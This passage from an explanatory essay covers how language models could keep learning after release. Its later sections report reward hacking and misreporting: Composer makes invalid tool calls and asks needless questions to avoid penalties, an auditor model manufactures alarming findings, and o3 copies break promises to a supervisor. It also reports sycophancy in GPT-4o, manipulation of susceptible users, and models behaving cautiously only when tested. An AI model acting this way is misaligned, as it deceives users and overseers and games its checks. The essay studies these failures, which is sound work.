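But a single user usually wants the model to stop doing some particular thing, not to improve by 2% on average, and fixing that one thing can have a large effect. If a correction raised the share of surviving edits from 50% to 80%, fewer than 40 edits from each version would be enough to detect the change. Users also often explain what was wrong. "Put the tests in a separate folder" identifies both the fault and the remedy, whereas rejecting a 200-line edit doesn't show which lines the user disliked. One person's experience may therefore contain enough information to learn from, if training can use the explanation and store it without damaging what the model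 has already learned.

### Why a small update can do damage

Javed says that updating a whole model on one example in the ordinary way harms the model's existing knowledge. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It can happen in a model with only two weights.

Suppose a model predicts delivery times in days. It applies $w_1$ to every order and adds $w_2$ for overseas orders. After thousands of domestic orders it has learned $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so it predicts one day for everything. Then an overseas order takes three days, two more than the model predicted. Ordinary gradient descent divides the correction equally between the two weights. The new values, $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, are right for the overseas order, but the model now predicts two days for domestic orders too. Training on a mixture of old and new orders would have found $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, which are right for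 both, and this is one reason large batches are safer. A language model has billions of weights, many of which serve several abilities at once, so correcting one ability can damage others in the same way.

The training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others by reinforcement learning, then tested them all on unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. Scores on these unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

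How much a model forgot depended on how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from the original. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $y$ is a response. Suppose a question has two equally good answers. The original model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning cuts the wrong answers to 1% and keeps A and B in the same proportion, the divergence is about 0.78. A supervised data set might happen to contain only B. Training on it could also cut the wrong answers to 1%, but if A fell to 1% as well, the divergence would be about 3.25. Reinforcement learning draws on answers the model already gives, so it tends to keep the ones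 the model prefers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal confirmed the explanation with a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They worked out which training labels would solve the task with the least change in the network's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the examples are close to what the model would have produced itself.

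Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The main cause was that the models learned from their own recent output. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. Models given supervised training also forgot much less when they generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data. This is encouraging for learning from users, because the records will often come from a slightly older version of the model.

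*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly. Slow learning is a serious drawback when all the data has to come from one person.

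A model that learned from a user for years would also go through many updates, which is a harder test than a single round of training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting on a benchmark where models that handle images and text learn a series of reasoning tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot models that learned one task after another, but only when the researchers combined reinforcement learning with a large pretrained model and a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning reduces the risk of forgetting but doesn't eliminate it.

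### Self-distillation, step by step

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and a user's ordinary work rarely provides a reliable one. *Self-distillation* instead gets its training signal from how context changes the model's predictions. Cursor used a form of it to correct individual mistakes in Composer 2.5's practice rollouts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that learns from an expert's example answers. Let $x$ be a task and $c$ some helpful context, such as an example or a correction.

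1. The model attempts the task without the helpful context and writes a response $y$. In this role it is the *student*.
2. The same model reads that response with $c$ in its context. At each position, it gives its own probabilities for the next token. In this role it is the *teacher*.
3. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities at every position.
4. It changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

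The quantity to reduce is

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$.

Suppose a user has told the model to send invoices to "billing", not "accounts". The next day, the model has to address an invoice. Without the correction in its context, the model (the student) gives "accounts" a probability of 60% and "billing" 10%. With the correction, the same model (the teacher) gives "accounts" 5% and "billing" 90%. The natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is about −2.5 for "accounts" and +2.2 for "billing". For most other words in the email, the correction makes little difference and this value is close to zero, so the update concentrates on the address. A single reward for the whole email would have raised or lowered the probability of every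 token in it, including the greeting.

The training signal comes from comparing the model with itself, so no verifier has to judge the email. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with the log ratio as the reward. But the quality of the reward depends on the context, so if the user gave the wrong address, self-distillation would teach the wrong address just as efficiently.

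The method also depends on the model making good use of the context. On one test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it was given an expert's answer to each one. The researchers read 50 of its chains of reasoning and found them valid, so it was not merely copying. Smaller models are worse at using the context. On chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did four points better at 7 billion parameters and seven points better at 14 billion.

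In another experiment, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. When it was trained only to predict the text of the articles, it answered just 9% of questions fully correctly. Supervised training on questions and answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation to 89%. The gap between these two methods was wider on questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, where supervised training scored 80% and self-distillation 98%. The poor result from text prediction supports Patel's argument that a model should not learn a job by memorising transcripts of each day's work.

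One model also learned three skills in succession by self-distillation and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill when training on the next began. But Shenfeld and colleagues found some loss of older abilities. Their method needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and the student model sometimes picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. They used good examples from experts and left learning from users' conversations to future work.

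Another problem, which Patel mentions, is that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its response follows from that mistake, so the teacher is giving feedback on text it would never have written. One remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the response from the error onwards.

### Learning from games without rules

The method in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to learning during deployment by starting from the model's own experience. The models played two simple text games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid to a goal while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. After each move, the game described what had happened and showed the new map, but gave no score.

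The model read the records of up to 50 games and wrote notes with general lessons about the rules and good strategies. Self-distillation then trained it to play without the notes the way it would have played with them. The improved model could play more games, write better notes and repeat the process.

| Success rate | Frozen Lake (1.7-billion-parameter model) | Sokoban (4-billion-parameter model) |
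|---|---|---|
| No experience | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Notes in the context | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| After training on the notes | 31.1% | 21.4% |

Raw records of the Sokoban games were much less useful than notes. They raised the success rate to 10.9% when placed in the model's context and left it at 7.8% after training. In Frozen Lake, the small model learned more from its own notes than from a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. The small model's ability to follow ordinary instructions stayed close to its original level.

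The notes needed few games, but each round of training on them used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, depending on the experiment. At ten tasks a working day, one employee would take about six months to supply 1,280 records and two and a half years to supply 6,400. The developer does not need access to the employee's computer during training, because the model practises its next move from points in the recorded sessions. That would make the method easier to use in a real workplace, where nobody can replay the original situation, although the games are very different from office work.

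### A hundred conversations, once each

*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) used far less experience. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a stream of 100 scenarios. In each one, this model (the defender) had to obey several complicated rules while another model (the attacker) played the user and tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. When the defender did not adapt, it succeeded in 27.2% of scenarios.

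The model attempted each scenario only once, so GRPO had no group of attempts to compare. Fallah and colleagues instead tried three methods that can learn from single attempts: PPO, which uses a value function; REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across different scenarios; and a form of self-distillation. The system stored recent attempts and trained on them repeatedly, changing only a LoRA adapter. This gets more out of scarce data, but the stored attempts gradually stop resembling what the current model would do. REINFORCE++ improved when attempts stayed in the store for up to 25 updates but became unstable at 50, while self-distillation could still use them at 50.

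| Method | Success on later, unseen scenarios | Final success on all scenarios | Later loss on earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The results on unseen scenarios are the best evidence of learning, since the final figures include scenarios the model had practised. An increase from about 27% to 61% within 100 scenarios is impressive, and a single busy user could supply that many. But all the scenarios tested the same skill, and an automatic verifier still checked every attempt. The comparison may also understate what context can do, because the model did slightly worse with past examples in its context than with no adaptation. Well-written notes might have done better, as they did in Sokoban.

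### Sleep and dreams

Repeated updates eventually interfere with each other because they change the same weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, try to avoid this by having the model alternate between periods of work and "sleep", during which it takes in nothing new.

The network contains blocks of weights that update at different rates. A fast block stores recent material but soon overwrites it. Before that happens, the system adds a small set of new weights to a slower block and trains only those, by a method similar to self-distillation, until the model behaves as it did before the fast block changed. In the delivery example, this would be like adding a third weight for overseas orders and leaving the other two alone. A developer can avoid enlarging the network by including unused weights at the start and activating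 them later, but that reserve is finite.

In the next stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model writes its own training material about what it has recently read. The system fine-tunes separate copies of the model on different samples of this material. It then rewards the model for writing the samples that improved a copy's score on a related test.

Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that was no longer in its context. The model answered 31.9% correctly before training and 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the passage. SEAL, an earlier method that also has a model write its own training data, reached 46.7%, and the full sleep method reached 48.9%. Without dreaming, in which the model studies the material in new forms, the sleep method reached only 35.7%, so most of the gain came from dreaming. With 200 passages at once, the full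 method scored 46.2% and SEAL 43.2%.

They also had models learn to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages missing from the pretraining data. A model that relied on context alone lost most of its gains when it had to learn both. The version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. On a test of abstract puzzles, the sleep method succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but the test had only eight held-out tasks.

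To apply dreaming to one person's job, someone would have to supply a test for identifying the useful dreams. Writing questions about a passage is easy, but it is much harder to test whether the model has understood how a particular manager likes to receive bad news.

Patel describes a more ambitious form of dreaming, in which the model builds practice environments based on what it has seen of a user's work. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours. For each step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games. Patel calls the idea speculative for language models because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

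Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) use "sleep" to mean something more temporary. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, a model goes over its recent context several times, stores the result in fast-changing weights, and then clears the context. More passes improved its performance, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. This helps a model get through a long task, but it doesn't by itself give the model lasting knowledge of a job.

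### Oak Lab's separate step sizes

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed would give every weight its own *step size*, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. In the delivery example, after thousands of domestic orders had confirmed the value of $w_1$, its step size would have shrunk almost to zero. The single overseas order would then change only $w_2$, from 0 to 2, making both predictions right. The network has to learn these step sizes along with the weights. Sutton expects most of them to be tiny, so that a new example changes only the weights it should.

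Sutton's second proposal addresses a different problem, which is that training gradually uses up the variety in a network's initial random weights. Networks usually get random weights only once, so one that has trained for a long time may have few unused features from which to build something new. *Continual backpropagation*, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding units with new random weights. Ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

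Nobody has yet shown that this combination works in a large language model. Javed doesn't think a developer could start updating an existing model this way, because the network must learn how to learn from the beginning. Someone would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, which is expensive for an untested method. Sutton said he hopes to combine the two ideas well in the next couple of years. Self-distillation, by comparison, works on existing models, and Cursor has used a form of it in training a commercial one. However, the self-distillation experiments described above used small models and narrow tasks.

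### Can notes do the same job?

Amodei expects context to supply most of what a model needs at work. A simple way to extend context is to save notes and search them later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this method in *Learning on the Job*, using agents whose weights never changed. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

The agents handled requests from simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. They attempted each of 97 tasks four times, in a new conversation each time. After each conversation, the agent was told whether it had left the bank's database in the correct state. It then wrote a rule for future use, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version of the experiment, an agent that had failed also received the correct sequence of actions.

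Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without a memory, 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received corrections. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. It succeeded at 26 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while the version without a memory did not improve.

The agents met the same tasks again after seeing the solutions, so they may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent had to recognise the situation in a fresh conversation, and that each model also benefited from reading the other's notes. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral succeeded 28.9% of the time. But a stored answer would help another model too, so the benefit from shared notes is rather weak evidence of general learning. The first round is more informative. By the later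 tasks in that round, an agent's memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet the agent did no better than one without a memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a different rule. Either way, the study shows that notes help when a problem recurs, but not that they help with new problems.

An agent may also fail to use its saved notes correctly. After Mistral had solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

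A model may need only notes to learn plain facts. In the experiment on natural disasters, a model with unchanged weights answered 91% of questions fully correctly when it had the right article in its context, slightly more than the 89% from self-distillation. However, the researchers always supplied the right article, and a real search would sometimes miss it. Changing the weights had a clearer advantage in Frozen Lake, where a player needs a skill as well as facts, but the comparison was uneven because the training used many more games than the notes did.

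These experiments also used small models, which are relatively poor at learning from context. A larger model would probably get more from its notes. It would also be a better teacher for self-distillation, so better in-context learning doesn't necessarily make weight updates less useful.

Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context but thinks the weights must still be able to change. His example is people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. A written reminder to watch their feet would not be enough. Few office jobs require relearning something so basic, but many include skills that take practice even when the instructions are clear.

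### What a token costs to remember

Patel's objection to relying on context is partly about memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it can refer back to them. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, he puts this at 320 KB per token, or about 2.6 million bits. He then divides the total size of the model's weights by the amount of text in its training:

$$\frac{70 \text{ billion weights} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \text{ trillion tokens}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

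The model therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token of context as per token of training data.

The calculation shows that a developer can't simply keep extending the context of a model like this. A million tokens would take up 320 GB, more than twice as much as the weights. Six months of work at 30,000 tokens a day would need about 1.3 TB for one user. Newer designs need less, and Patel mentions several ways of compressing or skipping parts of the stored context.

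Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record which one appeared. The model computed the rest of the 2.6 million bits from the text and could compute them again, so the 35-million-fold difference does not show that a model learns that much more from a token in its context. The text from those six months would fit in about 16 MB, so saving notes and searching them takes little storage and computation.

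The figure of 0.075 bits is also an average that depends on how much text Meta chose to use. Half as much text would have doubled it, even if the model had learned in the same way. The figure doesn't limit what a later update can store. A LoRA adapter with 10 million 16-bit weights, trained on a million tokens from one user, would have room for 160 bits per token, which is enough for one person's corrections. Patel himself doubts that the network's design is the main obstacle, and suspects that deciding what the update should teach is harder.

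## Errors in the reward: automatic checkers and real users compared

Training environments use a verifier to tell good outcomes from bad ones, while production reinforcement learning relies mostly on users' reactions. Developers want code that works and advice that helps, and both passing tests and satisfied users are only proxies for that. This is true even though users' reactions might seem closer to the real consequences that Silver and Sutton want rewards to measure. Training reinforces whatever scores well on the proxy, including mistakes that the proxy fails to catch.

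In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short stories and used the same model as the grader. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert, and they treated its scores as the truth. These scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, because the trained model was exploiting the grader's errors. At its best, the trained model had made only 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores.

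The results were much better when the researchers periodically had the expert review the writer's latest stories and retrained the grader on those reviews. The writer then made about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert's time. Graders trained on the expert's scores without the written reasons became exploitable sooner.

This is a point in favour of learning from use, since users react to the current model rather than an earlier one. It also suggests that a bare thumbs-up contains too little information. But unlike the expert in this experiment, who was right by definition, users can be wrong.

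### Cheating a checker

Models may copy expected values out of the tests. They may also split code into absurdly small functions to score well on a measure of complexity, an example from Jackson and colleagues at Cursor. These researchers point out that a model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, and there is nobody outside the benchmark to object.

Language-model graders can be even easier to fool. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had hidden in them. One reward scored how concerning the findings were, and another was a simple yes or no. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. A third reward, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same model,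 was harder to game. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare. They fixed the reward within the training environment, but only after they noticed the problem.

Developers can also penalise the model when a monitor flags a known hack. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. Suppose a model uses a crude hack in 20% of rollouts and a subtle one in another 2%, and the monitor catches 95% of the crude hacks and 10% of the subtle ones. It flags 19.2% of rollouts. Suppose that after training with the penalty, the crude hack has disappeared but the subtle one has spread to 15% of rollouts. The monitor now flags only 1.5%, so the developer would think the problem almost solved, though the true rate of hacking has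 fallen only from 22% to 15%.

Hu and colleagues propose using a monitor to detect hacks and confining what the model learns from them to a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

### Working out what the grader wants

A hack in a training environment harms nobody directly, but it matters more if it changes how the model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite it as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes a model behave worse on prompts unlike those it trained on. Their explanation is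 that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Developers can partly counter this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable (inoculation prompting), but Højmark and colleagues say it can still generalise in undesirable ways.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for that separate goal directly. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may have learned a narrow habit without reasoning about a grader, while a reward-seeker may do honest work as long as it believes its grader rewards honest work.

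Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents, such as papers and news articles, to change what they believed. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

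| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the training run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the training run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers found a similar trend in harmless matters of coding style, though not on every test. When the documents described a conflict between the grader and users or developers, models from later in the run sided with the grader more often. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

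All these versions came from a capability-focused run with no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. RLVR also doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and not finding the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but outsiders cannot run this kind of check on o3.

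The difference may be due to the variety of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

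Simple arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose a run has 100,000 rollouts, and each kind of environment has its own trick, which the model initially uses in one rollout in ten. In every kind of environment, the model also initially reasons about the grader in one rollout in a thousand. With 10 kinds of environment, training has about 1,000 chances to reinforce each trick and 100 to reinforce reasoning about the grader. With 1,000 kinds, it has 10 chances to reinforce each trick but still has 100 to reinforce the reasoning. If the reasoning were initially ten times rarer, ten times as many kinds of environment would restore the ratio between the two. *Physics of RL* reports roughly this trade-off.

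Amodei's plan relies on a wide range of training tasks to make models generalise, but the same breadth could teach a model to look for the grader. Variety should also favour doing what the user asked, since both strategies work on almost every task. Training can separate them only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user did not want, so which one a model learns depends heavily on how often graders are wrong.

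### What Composer learned from its users

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit any part of the production system, from data collection to reward calculation. They also think cheating is harder to get away with in live training. Real users are trying to get something done and are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempted hack effectively serves as a bug report.

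In one of two hacks Cursor describes, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a call. Suppose success earned 1 and failure −1. On a task Composer could complete 30% of the time, an honest attempt would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, whereas an invalid call would incur no penalty. The discarded examples did not change the weights, but training made failed attempts less likely, and some of their probability could shift to invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

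The other hack was harder to spot because it resembled asking about an ambiguous request, which Cursor wants Composer to do. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the problem through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

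These examples only modestly support the claim about users. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls, and monitoring revealed the excessive questions. Those questions probably annoyed some users, but that did not correct the model, because the reward kept favouring questions until engineers intervened. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. That is true by definition, as they say, but in a reward hack the reward has failed to capture what users want.

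Live use provides a second source of information that a sandbox lacks. When an assistant breaks a program, the programmer usually finds out the same day and says so, even if the reward missed the fault. Cursor's claim is reasonable for faults like this, which appear quickly and are visible to the user.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-known case of users liking a worse model is an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The source of this reward was much the same as in Cursor's live loop, but OpenAI used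 the ratings in an ordinary training run and then released the result.

OpenAI blamed the user ratings in combination with the update's changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

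User ratings can be a useful signal and still make a model flatter users if they carry too much weight. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while 60% of users approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering one does, by 0.75 to 0.70. The two score the same when ratings make up 40%, so a developer could raise the weight several times with the honest answer still ahead, and then find that the next increase reversed the model's behaviour.

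Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because a larger sample averages out differences between individual users but not preferences they share, and most people like to hear that they are right.

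The episode also partly supports Cursor's claim. OpenAI watched early use and feedback after the release, and within two days it was clear that something was wrong. Wide use of the model helped expose the problem, although users who enjoyed the flattery had helped cause it. But this flattery was blatant, and a model that had become only slightly more agreeable might have stayed in use for months.

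Older experiments suggest that the harm may also be concentrated in a few people. In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible. This is easy to miss in an average. If 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their approval from 60% to 100% while everyone else's stays the same, overall approval rises by 0.8 points, which would count as a small success in an A/B test.

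### Agreeing with users when only correct answers count

A more recent experiment suggests that rewarding correct answers does not avoid the problem. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with a remark that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right, and the checker made no mistakes.

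After 100 updates, the researchers gave the models new questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones. Training had rewarded only correct answers, but those answers had tended to agree with the suggestions.

Soubki and colleagues show that this follows an equation that the biologist George Price devised to describe natural selection. Let $s$ be 1 if a response follows the suggestion and 0 if it does not, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how often the model follows suggestions is then

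$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

the covariance between the two. Suppose half of all responses follow the suggestion and are right 50% of the time, while the other half are right 30% of the time. An update makes every right answer 15% more likely and every wrong answer 10% less likely. For the responses that follow the suggestion, the average $\omega$ is 0.5 × 1.15 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.025, so their share rises from 50% to 51.25%. A hundred such updates can add up to a large change.

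By the same equation, a model that already did the sums perfectly would have learned nothing from the suggestions, because following them would not have made it right more often. The model had only half a billion parameters, which is very small, and a better one would not need help with this arithmetic. But developers choose training tasks that a model sometimes fails, since GRPO learns nothing from the rest, and on those tasks the user's guess may well be worth following. The result strengthens the concern about simulated users who always have the right facts. A model that practises with them may learn to defer to users, and the verifier would report no error because deferring works in that environment.

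The choice of tasks caused this problem. If the suggestions had been right less often than the model's own answers, the model would have learned to follow them less. A developer can make suggestions less accurate in a training environment but has no such control over live users.

### Harm to other people, and harm that comes late

Users are poorly placed to report harm to other people. For example, a landlord might ask an agent to write to a tenant, and the letter might misstate the tenant's rights. If the tenant then moves out, the landlord is pleased, and the developer can record only positive reactions because the tenant, the only person with a reason to complain, is not a customer. The broken promises in the o3 experiment are similar, since whoever set the task gets finished work while the supervisor is deceived.

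An automatic checker can do better here, because a developer can write other people's interests into it. FrontierCode does something like this when it fails a change that works today but would cause trouble for whoever maintains the code later. A rubric for the landlord's letter could likewise require every statement about the law to be accurate. This protects people only from harms that somebody thought to include. If a language model does the marking, the agent may also learn to get high marks from it without meeting the criteria.

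Both kinds of reward can miss delayed effects. A verifier that runs at the end of a rollout does not measure anything that would have happened later. Users mostly react at once, but a person who gets bad encouragement may feel better that evening and worse a year later. In a statement of 29 April 2025, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

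In principle, a live system could wait for the later outcome. But Cursor updates Composer so often that a fault that took 90 days to surface would come from a version up to 432 updates old. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on data from older versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has to choose between fresh data and data that includes the late consequences.

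Sutton's answer would be a value function. It might learn that a certain kind of quick fix tends to cause a failure months later, and lower its estimate as soon as the agent makes one. It could learn this only if someone recorded the failures and traced them back to the fixes. For code, a company could do this by following a random sample of accepted edits for a year and checking whether users' first reactions predicted which ones caused trouble. This would be much harder for advice about a marriage or a career, because the developer may never find out what happened.

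## Testing and safeguarding a model that changes after release

Before a model is released, its developer, and sometimes a government institute, tests whether it will help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. If the weights then stay fixed, users get the same model that the testers examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that current safety methods rely on this being true, and that it stops being true once a model learns from its users.

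The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, its weights change whenever users accept or reject its work. Some users are security researchers, and the assistant learns from them how attacks work. Others object when it refuses something. Most of them have a good reason, so the assistant, which learns from users' satisfaction, gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise a test and behave more cautiously during one. All of this can happen without anyone attacking the model, and after six months the evaluators' report no longer describes it accurately.

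Evaluators could keep testing the model after release, but Oxford AIGI points out that the model might then learn how to pass the tests. A developer can reduce that risk by leaving test sessions out of the training data.

Amodei gave a similar reason for keeping weights fixed in a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Douthat asked how stable alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend, would be across millions of interacting agents. Amodei replied that the agents all have the same fixed weights, "so the alignment is a constant thing", which had made the problem easier. He said that continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He suggested that developers might keep AI safe by avoiding continual learning. He was sceptical of international treaties on AI, but thought that a treaty ruling out one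 particular path at least had a chance.

### Fixed weights with a growing memory

Amodei's argument is weaker for agents that keep notes, because a model's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and save the strategies it found useful. The model's weights did not change. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with its saved strategies in the context. It did what the attacker wanted on 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

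The researchers also gave seven leading models records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback it had received. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback, even though it was bad for the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often real histories would mislead an agent.

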